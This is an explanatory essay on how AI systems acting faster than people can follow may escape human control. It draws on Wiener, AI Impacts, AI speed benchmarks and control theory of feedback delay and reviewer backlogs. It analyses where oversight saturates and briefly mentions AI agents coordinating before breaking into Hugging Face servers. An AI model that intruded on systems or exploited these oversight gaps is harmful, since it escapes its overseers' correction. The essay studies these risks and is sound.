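# Machines That Act Faster Than People Can Follow: Speed and the Loss of Human Control

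## What does it mean for machines to act faster than people can follow?

Loss of control through speed is the possibility that AI systems will act, or change the world around them, too quickly for people to correct them. The idea predates modern AI. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), proposed it in a lecture in December 1959, and the journal *Science* published a version the following May. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that people may intervene too late to correct a machine. He was responding to the common assumption that people can always interfere with a machine, or change its instructions, because they made it, which he accepted only in theory.

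Wiener wrote that, over a limited range of work, machines act far faster and far more precisely than people. This matters even when a machine is no more intelligent than its owner. It may finish a task long before anyone understands how it did so, by which time criticism can no longer prevent the damage. Wiener gave the example of a car that may already have hit a wall by the time its driver has seen the danger and tried to stop. He concluded that people's understanding of their machines has to keep pace with the machines' performance. This is harder with machines that learn, because their designers lose sight of many of the steps behind the machines' conclusions. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, the checkers-playing machines of the day could already outplay the person who had programmed them.

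Wiener's central point is that an off switch does not solve the problem, because people may not know until too late when to use it. Human control depends on feedback, in which a person acts, sees the result and adjusts. Wiener compared an operator who lacks timely information to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be healthy but who cannot stand up because he gets no signals about the position of his limbs.

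Two stories show human control failing at different points. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns before his master returns. He can see that something is wrong, but he doesn't know the charm that stops the broom. Wiener remarked that if the boy had had to look for it in his master's library, he might have drowned first. In the other story, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner could halt production on any day, but he goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. This can happen without superhuman speed, as long as the factory works faster than news of the problem reaches its owner.

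Wiener then argued more generally that people and machines work on different time scales and "do not gear together without serious difficulties". He thought the trouble arises whenever two controllers on very different time scales act together, whichever is faster. An individual scientist has the opposite problem from the driver, because science as a whole moves so slowly that one person sees only a small part of it. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a fast machine once it has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is what they really want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

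Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied to Wiener in *Science* that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he argued that a machine has no will, and that its apparent intentions are those of its programmer or follow from them by the programmer's rules. His argument bears on whether machines can have purposes of their own, but Wiener's car hits the wall without having any. The journalist Doug Hill, in *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* (2017), calls speed Wiener's most basic reason for expecting the penalties for human errors of foresight to grow, although Wiener also worried about too much information and corrupt information.

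### Speed, response and supervision

"Fast" can mean low latency or high throughput. Latency is the time from an input to the response, such as the time a coffee bar takes to make an espresso after a customer orders it. Throughput is the amount of work done per unit of time, by one system or by many copies together, such as the number of cups the bar makes in an hour. Adding a second barista with a second machine doubles the throughput without making any single espresso faster. A speed-up factor compares the speed of one system with that of one person on the same mental work. At a factor of 100, the system does 100 days of human work in one day.

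A company can run many copies of an AI model at once, so a person who has to check all their output may fall behind even if each copy works at an ordinary human pace. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which people can no longer keep up with the speed and scale of actions by AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. Oversight saturation can go unnoticed for a long time before any particular failure slips through.

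The relevant measure for people is response time, which is how long they need to notice a problem, understand it, decide and act. A cook who smells burning has to find the pan, see whether it is smoking or alight, choose between the tap and the lid, and then move. Organisations go through the same stages with more people involved. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites an intrusion, documented by the security firm CrowdStrike, that spread from one part of a network to another in 27 seconds. Even diligent staff cannot notice, evaluate, escalate and act in that time.

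Oversight means watching what a system does and having the power to correct or stop it. Legal and technical definitions combine these two elements. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) requires that people can monitor agents in real time and override them where necessary, and adds that emergency switches and rollbacks may be of little use against irreversible actions. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) define oversight a little more broadly, as the means by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system.

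People commonly keep control of a machine in one of two ways. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens, as when a banking app holds a transfer until the customer taps "confirm". With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, much as a driving instructor watches a learner drive and can press a second brake pedal.

Whether a person is in the loop or on the loop depends partly on which process is being described. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, uses the example of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. The driver is in the loop for driving the car, because they steer and decide when to switch the system on, but only on the loop for managing speed and distance. Policy can also move a machine from one category to the other without changing the hardware. According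 to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the defence company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive described an arrangement in 2023 in which the operator still had to make the final decision on each target.

A system with a person in the loop has to wait for that person, and the faster the machine, the more of its advantage is lost to waiting. A system with a person on the loop does not wait, which creates risk because the supervisor can prevent harm only by responding before it happens. Anyone in a hurry therefore has a reason to move people from "in" to "on" the loop. DiNapoli quotes General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the US Northern Command, urging this move before a Senate committee in 2020 so that the military could make decisions "at the speed of relevance". O'Shaughnessy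 still wanted people to keep the key ethical decisions.

### The modern argument

Wiener wrote about particular machines and their operators. The present-day version concerns humanity as a whole. Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart set it out in 2024 for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) has four steps:

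1. Advancing AI may produce very rapid changes in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
2. Faster change leaves people less able to exert meaningful control over events, because they need time to make choices that are better than random.
3. The pace of the events that matter could become so fast that people have next to no part in them.
4. If people are not continuously involved in choosing the future, the future is likely to be bad by human standards.

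Speed matters to control in this argument because choosing well takes time. Control is meant broadly here and includes noticing problems while they are small, adjusting course, foreseeing trouble and preparing for it, and understanding a situation before picking a response, all of which take time. Wiener's car illustrates this again, now with its stopping distance split into the part covered while the driver reacts and the part covered while the car brakes. At 30 metres a second, a driver who takes a second and a half to react has travelled 45 metres before the brakes do anything, a distance that better brakes cannot shorten.

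AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* gives a shorter version of the argument, with an example from the video game Tetris, in which the blocks fall faster and faster. The player's moves get worse as the time for each one shrinks, until the game is over, but there is no single moment when the player loses control. The list also states that AI advances produce rapid change, which is only a possibility in the longer version. Both versions come with counterarguments, including that AI may speed up the ways people take part.

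The list separates this argument from "loss of control via inferiority", in which people hand over decisions because AI systems make better ones, and end up like a child king among competent advisers. Speed alone could in principle have the same result, even if the machines were no wiser than the people they outpace. In practice the two arguments overlap, and AI Impacts treats very fast action as one form of superiority.

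### Four kinds of speed

Several different things could speed up, and the argument changes with each.

AI systems may act much faster than the people whose work they take over. This is the case Wiener described and the main subject here. The relevant time is between the start of an action and its consequences, and it may be milliseconds or weeks.

AI may also be developing fast, with new systems arriving much closer together than comparable technologies have in the past. Knowledge about AI could then go out of date. AI Impacts quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's point that if little calendar time separates the first serious warning signs from the arrival of highly capable systems, researchers and governments have little time to learn from the warnings.

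AI might also help produce other technologies, such as weapons, much faster than in the past. Jobs, laws and social habits may change faster in response to new technology than they used to.

A system can be fast in one of these senses and slow in another. A trading program that reacts in a thousandth of a second may run unchanged for ten years, which gives regulators plenty of time to study it even though no one can intervene in a single trade. A model that works no faster than a clerk could still cause trouble if its makers replaced it every month with one that behaved differently. The speed of action determines whether a person can step in while the system is acting. The other three mainly affect whether institutions can respond in time, through legislation, a safety agency or a company's own rules, before the situation has passed.

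### Loss of control, disempowerment and extinction

Writers on AI risk often treat these three outcomes as one. Where speed is the concern, loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a system in time to affect outcomes that matter to them. The loss can be local and brief. If a program empties a company's account in the minute before anyone can freeze it, people have lost control of it in this sense, even though the company may sue, recover the money and stay in business.

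Official definitions of loss of control differ in how much they require. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which AI systems must be operating outside anyone's control and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. The emptied account would not meet that definition. The report focuses on "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the measures meant to restrain them, rather than the "passive" kind, which comes from relying on AI too much. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both. People can lose control of a machine because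 of its speed even if it doesn't resist them, though speed would also make a resisting machine harder to stop.

Disempowerment is broader and usually slower: people lose influence over the course of events, whether or not anyone is physically harmed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes people who can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes, and it distinguishes two degrees. In relative disempowerment, people may stay rich or even grow richer while their share of influence over the economy shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a world that looks wealthy. Both can happen without any system suddenly escaping human control.

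People can hand work to machines without being disempowered. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people who delegate may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. In their account, disempowerment becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to regain control. Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), thinks permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, but he allows that someone optimistic about the future the AI systems would create could see the loss as much smaller.

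A loss of control would lead to human extinction only if further steps followed. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) call an AI technology "prepotent" if it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if everyone in it agreed to try. A technology could qualify by copying itself and using up physical resources too quickly for civilisation to intervene. A prepotent technology is "unsurvivable" if it also brings about conditions in which humans cannot live. Critch and Krueger argue that prepotent technology would probably be unsurvivable unless its makers took great care, because human bodies tolerate only a narrow range of air, temperature and food. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), however, the result need not be extinction or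 catastrophe even where regaining control is impossible.

The four steps from AI Impacts end with a future that is bad by human standards, but they do not mention extinction. In its list, the group classifies an argument as being about existential risk if it points to either human extinction or a drastic long-term limit on human influence.

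## How much faster than people are AI systems?

Writers on AI risk often say that AI systems are ten million times faster than people. In *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, Andrew Critch describes introducing people to AI risk with a slow-motion video in which people hardly move while a train comes to a stop. He then asks them to imagine AI systems acting ten million times faster than humans for a whole year. One commenter calculated from the frame rates that the video slows the scene by a factor of only about 26.

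The figure of ten million comes from dividing the clock speed of a computer chip, about a billion ticks a second (1 GHz), by the rate at which a neuron can fire, about a hundred times a second (100 Hz). The neuron figure is uncertain. Another commenter put the fastest neurons at around 1,000 Hz and the median at around 1 Hz, so the same calculation could give anything from a million to a billion.

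How much work a machine can do in a given time depends heavily on which speed factor is right. The table shows how long a person would need to do the work a machine does in each of three intervals.

| Speed-up factor | A quarter-second reaction | An hour's meeting | A year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 seconds | 10 hours | 10 years |
| 100 | 25 seconds | about 4 days | 100 years |
| 10,000 | about 42 minutes | about 14 months | 10,000 years |
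| 10 million | about 29 days | about 1,140 years | 10 million years |

Before a startled person can move, a machine 10 times faster has the equivalent of a couple of seconds to act, and one ten million times faster has the equivalent of a month. The table counts all 24 hours of the day, and machines don't sleep. Someone with a 40-hour job works for less than a quarter of the week, so a machine that thought at human speed would still get through about four times as much.

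### Clock speed and speed of thought

A computer chip does very little in a single tick of its clock. Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, worked out how long an A100, a widely used data-centre chip, takes to fetch data and do calculations. Its clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second, but the chip needs about 30 ticks to reach its nearest shared store of data and 200 to 350 to reach the next. A matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a language model, takes at least 4.5 microseconds, or about 100 if it is to use the chip efficiently.

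A large model might have 100 layers with two such multiplications in each, and each multiplication has to wait for the result of the one before. Producing one token (a word or part of one) therefore takes 200 × 100 microseconds, or 20 milliseconds. The model needs that token before it can start on the next, so it can write about 50 tokens a second. Each token takes about 28 million clock ticks. The chip can handle many other requests during the same 20 milliseconds, which raises its throughput but doesn't make any single answer arrive sooner.

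Erdil prefers to compare operations per second. He uses a common estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, about as many as one H100, the A100's successor. From this he concludes that the models of 2024 did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. That conclusion goes too far, because operations per second measure how much work a system can do and are a poor guide to how soon it finishes a particular task. By Erdil's own figures, a brain has the capacity to run a language model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second, but nobody can write or speak nearly that fast.

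The factor also varies widely with the task. In the discussion below Erdil's post, one commenter estimates that computers are at least ten billion times faster than people at multiplying large numbers, but only about 20 times faster at writing text. A machine can also become good at a task before it becomes fast at it. According to the same discussion, a home computer in 1997 could match the best human chess players only if it had far more time than they did.

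### How fast models write

Tokens per second can be compared with how fast people type, talk and read. A quick typist manages about one word a second, and people in conversation speak two or three. *AI baked into silicon* (2026) puts a fast reader at about five tokens a second, but that is a little under four words, which is closer to an ordinary pace than a fast one. Thinking has no such unit, so any figure for its speed is a guess.

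In early November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* listed the leading models of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as writing 67 to 94 tokens a second on their highest settings, not far above Erdil's 50. Some systems are much faster. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs its GPT-5.6 Sol model on chips made by Cerebras at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the standard speed. Cerebras chips also ran Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), at 981 tokens a second, according to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026).

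These gains come from spending less time moving data, not from a higher clock speed. In *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, written for Cerebras, Er (2026) explains that ordinary chips spend much of their time fetching the model's parameters from separate memory for each new token. Cerebras keeps the parameters on a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer.

The start-up Taalas built a model into the circuits of a chip. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports the company's figure of almost 17,000 tokens a second for each user. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, is small and dates from July 2024. Willison (2026) adds in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* that Taalas compressed it aggressively. He did not post a video of the demonstration because the text appeared so quickly that the video would have looked like a screenshot.

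| System | Tokens per second | Multiple of a reader at 5 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 67 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 89 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 94 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | up to 150 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips | 981 | 196 |
| Celeris-1 | 1,581 | 316 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on the Taalas chip | almost 17,000 | about 3,400 |

Faster models are often less capable. Celeris-1 is the fastest model on the leaderboard but has no score on the leaderboard's intelligence index. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the third fastest at 428 tokens a second, scores 14 on that index, compared with 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon.

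A model that writes fast may still be slow to answer. Today's leading models work through a problem in text before they reply. At its highest setting, Claude Opus 5.5 took over ten minutes to begin a reply, which it then wrote in five seconds. If it thinks as fast as it writes, it generated about 59,000 tokens before that reply began. At its lowest setting, it began replying after 11 seconds. Tokens may also be becoming a less useful measure of thought. Fast Company Middle East cites reports that GPT-6 Astra does more of its reasoning in internal states that never become text.

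### How long whole tasks take

The time an agent takes to finish a job matters more for human control than how fast it writes text. METR, a research group, tests AI agents on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that it has also paid skilled people to attempt. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are "typically several times faster than humans" on the tasks they complete. If "several" means five, a job that takes a person eight hours takes an agent a little over an hour and a half. METR gives no exact times because they vary a lot with the company running the model and the agent's set-up.

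Much of the agents' advantage comes from taking fewer steps, having less to look up, and often writing a program in one go where a person would build it up by trial and error, rather than from raw speed. METR also warns that its human times are probably too long, because the people it hires don't know the project as well as an employee would. This would make the agents look faster than they are.

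METR is best known for its "time horizon" measure. A model with a time horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself takes, although it is easily mistaken for a measure of speed.

Faster chips speed up an AI system's writing more than they speed up whole tasks. In Er's tests, Ultrafast finished the office and professional tasks of a benchmark called GDPval 5.6 times faster than the standard service, though OpenAI advertises up to 14 times the output speed. Both figures can be right if about 12 per cent of the original time went on steps that got no faster, such as running programs or opening files. Ultrafast also answered the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, in 11 hours and 11 minutes, an average of 16 seconds a question. Anthropic's Claude Fable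 5 took more than 78 hours.

### Faster thought and more copies

Running more agents increases throughput but does not reduce latency. Ten thousand agents working at a human pace do as much in an hour as one agent working 10,000 times as fast. But in the quarter of a second that a person takes to react, each of the ten thousand can do only as much as a person could in that time.

Running more copies of an AI system speeds up a job only when the work can be divided among them. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people or agents could each take one. Debugging a complicated program is harder to divide, because each repair reveals the next fault and somebody has to remember what has already failed. Extra agents might try several repairs at once, but they cannot start on a fault that nobody has found yet.

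One fast system can do the work of many slower copies more easily than the copies can match its speed. A commenter on Critch's post points out that a system thinking 1,000 times faster than a person could pass itself off as 1,000 different people by switching between conversations. But 1,000 thinkers working at human speed cannot combine their efforts to answer one urgent question 1,000 times faster.

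To some extent, the owner of the hardware can choose whether the same chips serve many users slowly or a few users quickly. SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras Faster Tokens Please* describes chips like those from Cerebras as a way to increase both speed and the number of users served, at a higher price.

Ten thousand ordinary agents may be as hard for people to follow as one very fast one. If each agent writes a word a second, together they produce 36 million words an hour, which would take one person 2,500 hours to read at four words a second. An employer could in principle hire 2,500 readers, or have a few people check samples, but each reader would see only a small fraction of the output. That matters if the agents coordinate, as agents did before breaking into servers at the AI company Hugging Face. Hiring more readers would not help against a single agent that acts within a quarter of a second,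 because adding people does not make any of them react faster.

### What physics allows

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known claim about how much faster than people machines could think. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they write that the laws of physics permit minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than humans, "if not millions or billions". They start from the same comparison of transistors with neurons, then suppose that a machine needs 1,000 transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of one neural spike. This reduces the machine's speed advantage from a factor of ten million to 10,000.

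Critics object that a neuron does far more computing than this allows, perhaps enough to need billions of transistor operations for each spike. The objection is strong if it concerns the total amount of work, but Yudkowsky and Soares are counting only the operations that must happen in sequence, which can be far fewer. A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers may contain some 20,000 transistors, but many of them switch at the same time, so the answer can be ready in about eight ticks. Yudkowsky and Soares add that brains tend to compute in parallel, which would keep the sequence short.

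Their calculation covers the information passed on by a spike but, as they acknowledge, omits the work of deciding whether the neuron should fire. They know of no scientific consensus on how much computing that takes, but would be surprised if it needed well over 1,000 steps in a row. They say the comparison is not a prediction about simulating a neuron in full detail. They make a reasonable case that transistors could support thought 10,000 times faster than ours, provided somebody finds the right computations and builds a machine to suit them. The supplement does not show that anyone could do this with the chips now in data centres, which lose most of their time to the delays Erdil described.

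In reply to Erdil, an engineer who works on AI chips sketched such a machine, with a separate multiplying circuit for every connection in the model. He thought it could run one to two million times faster than the brain. For a model the size of GPT-3.5, it would need about 310,000 times the silicon of an H100. Erdil answered that a brain-like system built this way would be so large that the speed of light would limit its clock speed to around 300 kHz. The engineer replied that using many smaller chips with optical links would avoid this limit. He did not expect anyone to build the machine, however, because slower chips that share their circuits earn more for the same silicon and power. The Taalas chip applies a similar idea to a very small model.

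### Measured, projected and conceivable speeds

On whole tasks, AI systems have been measured at "several" times human speed, which probably means less than 10. The factor may already be higher on the fastest hardware. An agent five times faster than a person would become 28 times faster if a service like Ultrafast sped it up 5.6 times, though nobody has timed people and Ultrafast on the same tasks. For text alone, capable models can write more than 100 times faster than people read. The Taalas chip writes more than 10,000 times faster than a typist, but its model is too weak to do a skilled person's work, so that figure is not a true speed-up.

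A factor of 100 on whole tasks is a fairly modest projection. Summify, which publishes automated summaries, reports plans for a Cerebras system in 2027 that would run the most capable models at 5,000 tokens a second, more than six times the speed of Ultrafast. A rough calculation from Erdil's figures gives a factor of 100. An efficient matrix multiplication takes 100 microseconds and a round of neural firing takes 10 milliseconds, so an ordinary chip would be 100 times faster than a brain if one multiplication did the job of one round of firing. One of Critch's commenters, who thought a factor of ten million far-fetched, called 100 "totally plausible" and said that the argument about risk mostly holds at that speed. A contributor to *Good depictions of speed mismatches between advanced AI* notes that a ten-million-fold advantage would still leave a factor of 100 even if engineers were 100,000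 times worse than the brain at dividing up work.

It is physically conceivable that a machine could think as well as a person and 10,000 times faster, but no existing system comes close. The figure of ten million times faster has even weaker support. It assumes that a machine could do everything a neuron does between two spikes in a single clock cycle, although one multiplication can take eight cycles.

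## When does a slow controller lose control of a fast process?

Control theory is the mathematics of keeping a process near a target by measuring and correcting it. It lets us quantify the problem faced by Wiener's driver, who sees the wall too late. The key quantity is the feedback delay, the time between a change in the process and the moment the controller's correction takes effect. Processes range from those that hardly change during this delay to those that go badly wrong.

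### Errors that grow during the delay

Suppose a faulty program is corrupting a company's records, and the number of bad records doubles every hour. If a team takes eight hours to correct the fault, it will find 256 times as many bad records as there were at the start. In general, an error that grows exponentially at rate λ doubles every 0.693/λ units of time. If the correction takes effect after a delay of τ, the error will have grown by a factor of e^(λτ), where e is about 2.718.

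| Doubling time | Growth in 10 minutes | Growth in 1 hour | Growth in 8 hours | Delay at which simple feedback fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2 times | 64 times | 281 trillion times | 14 minutes |
| 1 hour | 1.12 times | 2 times | 256 times | 87 minutes |
| 1 day | 1.005 times | 1.03 times | 1.26 times | 35 hours |
| 1 week | 1.001 times | 1.004 times | 1.03 times | 10 days |

No real fault would grow 281 trillion times, because it would corrupt all of the company's records first. At the other end of the table, where λτ is small, delay has only a minor effect. *To react or not to react?* (2014), a study of people balancing a simulated stick, used the same formula and reached the same conclusion.

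Speeding up a process multiplies λ, the rate at which errors grow, by the same factor. An error that doubles once a day grows by 3 per cent in an hour. If the process runs 100 times faster, the error doubles every 14 minutes and grows 18-fold in an hour.

The last column of the table comes from a stricter condition. The simplest way to control something is proportional feedback, which means correcting in proportion to the error, as a driver turns the wheel further the more the car has drifted. The error grows at a rate of λ times its present size, but a controller with delay τ corrects it at a rate of k times its size τ ago, where k is the strength of the correction. *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (Kunisch and Rodrigues, 2025) shows that no value of k can stabilise such a process unless λτ is below 1. The delay must therefore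 be shorter than about 1.44 times the error's doubling time.

To see where the 1 comes from, suppose the error is rising steadily by b units an hour and k equals λ, since the correction has to be at least as strong as the growth. The controller's reading is τ hours old, so it is too low by bτ. That much of the error goes uncorrected and adds λbτ units an hour. The rise slows down if this is less than b, which means λτ is less than 1, and speeds up if λτ is more than 1.

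A stronger correction makes matters worse, because the controller keeps pushing after the error has gone and creates a new error in the opposite direction. By Kunisch and Rodrigues' formula, a correction of twice the minimum strength works only if λτ is below about 0.60, and one of ten times the minimum strength works only if λτ is below 0.15. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025) gives an example in which a slower actuator (the part that carries out the correction) makes a working controller amplify the error.

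A controller with a good model of the process can stabilise it even when λτ is above 1. Kunisch and Rodrigues' method does this by estimating the present state, adding the effect of corrections already on their way, and predicting where the process will be when the next correction arrives. The method cannot allow for an unforeseen disturbance, which still grows throughout the delay.

Measurement errors cause a similar problem. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, showed that the worst-case amplification of measurement errors is at least e^(λτ), whatever method the controller uses. That is a factor of about 20 when λτ is 3 and about 22,000 when it is 10, at which point a controller that relies on prediction needs almost perfect measurements.

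### The shortest stick a person can balance

The same limits apply to balancing a stick on a fingertip. A short stick falls faster than a long one, which is why a broom is easier to balance than a pencil. For a stick of length L that is much lighter than the arm beneath it, the growth rate is the square root of 3g/(2L), where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared).

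People can see how fast the stick is tipping as well as how far, and a controller that uses both can cope with a λτ of up to √2, or about 1.41, instead of 1. Squaring both sides and rearranging gives the shortest stick that such a controller can balance:

L = ¾ gτ²

Insperger and Milton (2017), in *Stick balancing with feedback delay, sensory dead zone, acceleration and jerk limitation*, put a skilled balancer's delay at 230 milliseconds, which means the shortest stick they could balance would be 39 cm. Yet experts have balanced a 30 cm stick for four minutes, which Insperger and Milton take as evidence that experts predict the stick's movement. In their simulations, a perfect internal model cancelled the delay and lowered the limit to 6 cm. The remaining limit depended on how small a tilt people can perceive and how sharply they can move their hands. Real people do much worse because their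 senses, movements and internal models are imperfect.

In *Virtual stick balancing*, Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019) tested the formula on 27 beginners, who used a computer mouse to balance a stick on a screen. The equipment had a delay of 122 milliseconds, and the experimenters added as much as 300 more in steps of 50. The shortest stick that people could balance grew roughly with the square of the total delay, as the formula predicts, and the fit was good for 21 of the 27. Everyone needed a longer stick than the theoretical minimum. In the model, a 10 per cent error in the strength of one part of the correction more than doubles the minimum length, so a controller close to the limit can tolerate almost no error.

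Practice helps a great deal. *Instability and Information* (2015) reports that novices balanced a 56 cm stick for an average of 14 seconds at first, and for more than 100 seconds by the third day. They dropped a 25 cm stick far sooner. Where people look also matters. Leong and Doyle point out that a long stick watched at a low point is harder to balance than a shorter stick watched at its tip, even though the person reacts just as quickly.

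### How many responses and how much information?

A controller can also fail because it has too few responses. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, called this the law of requisite variety, where variety means the number of different states or actions available. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) quotes his short version, "variety can destroy variety". If a machine can go wrong in 12 ways and its operator has only three remedies, they can at best reduce the 12 faults to four different outcomes. Getting the same good outcome every time would take 12 remedies.

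This arithmetic assumes that each fault needs its own remedy. But an off switch works against many faults at once, and a trading halt likewise stops a market without anyone having to know why prices are falling. Both also stop everything useful that the system was doing.

Several recent works apply Ashby's law to AI. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, treat lack of reaction time as a form of insufficient variety, since a response that comes too late has the same effect as no response. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a single audit cannot be the only check on a fleet of AI agents, because the agents keep producing new behaviour after the audit. The paper presents this as an application of the law, not a proof.

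The controller also needs information about the process it controls. *The CASE Framework* (2026) draws on a related result by Roger Conant and Ashby, that every good regulator of a system must contain a model of that system. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* tested what an AI judge, a language model that checks another model's work, needs to see. The feedback loop scored −0.120 when the judge saw none of the constraints in an instruction, +0.042 when it saw 63 per cent of them, and +0.048 when it saw them all, so most of the benefit came well before the judge had complete information.

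The data-rate theorem sets a minimum rate at which a controller must receive information to keep an unstable process under control. Suppose you know an object's position to within 1 cm, and the uncertainty doubles every hour. After an hour you know the position only to within 2 cm. The answer to one yes-or-no question ("is it in the left half?") brings the range back to 1 cm. You therefore need at least one bit of information per doubling time, or you will gradually lose track of the object. If a process is unstable in several independent ways, the minimum rates for each are added together. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) notes that the minimum depends on no property of the process except these growth rates.

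The minimum information rate is low. A process that doubles every ten minutes needs six bits an hour, and a person who answers one yes-or-no question a second supplies 3,600. As a single process gets faster, people fail to respond in time long before they supply too few bits. But a million agents whose errors each double every hour, independently of one another, would need a million bits an hour, which would take 278 people who each answer a question every second, never rest and always get the right question.

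The theorem in this form covers linear processes without noise. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains that in nonlinear systems, holding a process near one point is a different problem from keeping it within a region or bringing it back from any state. For AI agents, *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) concludes that engineers should check the communication channel before trying to improve the controller, since a better decision rule does not help if the corrections cannot get through fast enough.

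### When reviewers fall behind

A person who approves or rejects an AI system's actions one at a time faces a simpler limit. *AI Space Physics* (2026) models the backlog as last hour's backlog plus new arrivals, minus the number that reviewers can check. If reviewers can check 100 actions an hour and agents produce 120, the backlog grows by 20 an hour. After a 40-hour week it stands at 800, and a new action has to wait eight hours. The backlog and the wait keep growing as long as arrivals exceed capacity. The wait is part of the feedback delay, so too little review capacity eventually makes feedback too slow as well.

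Waits get long even before that point, because actions arrive unevenly and some take longer to check than others. In the standard textbook model, when a reviewer is busy 90 per cent of the time, the average time from an action's arrival to the end of its check is ten times the length of an average check. When the reviewer is busy 99 per cent of the time, it is 100 times as long.

The alternative is to check less. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) expresses the condition for proper review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the time each one needs and C is the reviewers' total time. When V × L exceeds C, reviewers must skip some items or look at each less carefully. In the example above, they could check 83 per cent of the actions. If the agents became ten times faster, they could check 8 per cent. *Queue & AI* (2026) describes how a long queue leads reviewers to check each AI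 draft less thoroughly, because every extra minute on one draft delays all the work behind it.

Hiring more reviewers delays overload by less than one might expect. Naito calculates that if the load grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling capacity postpones overload by 2.6 years, and permanently removing 95 per cent of the load postpones it by 11.4 years. Limiting submissions works better because it slows the growth itself. In 2026, for example, the preprint server arXiv restricted each submitter to two papers a month. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

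Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis and applies it only where anyone can submit work and no mechanical test can check that work. A company that runs its own agents can slow them down or run fewer of them, if it is willing to accept less output.

The amount of checking also depends on the agent, and accuracy alone is a poor guide to how many reviewers an agent will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To bring both up to 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's.

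### Why a speed gap alone proves little

A fast process is hard to control only if its errors grow or if someone has to check every step. If λ is negative, errors shrink by themselves. A stick hanging from your hand comes back to rest after a knock, however slow your reactions are. Similarly, someone who looks in once a day can supervise a program that sorts a million files a second, as long as one misplaced file doesn't cause others.

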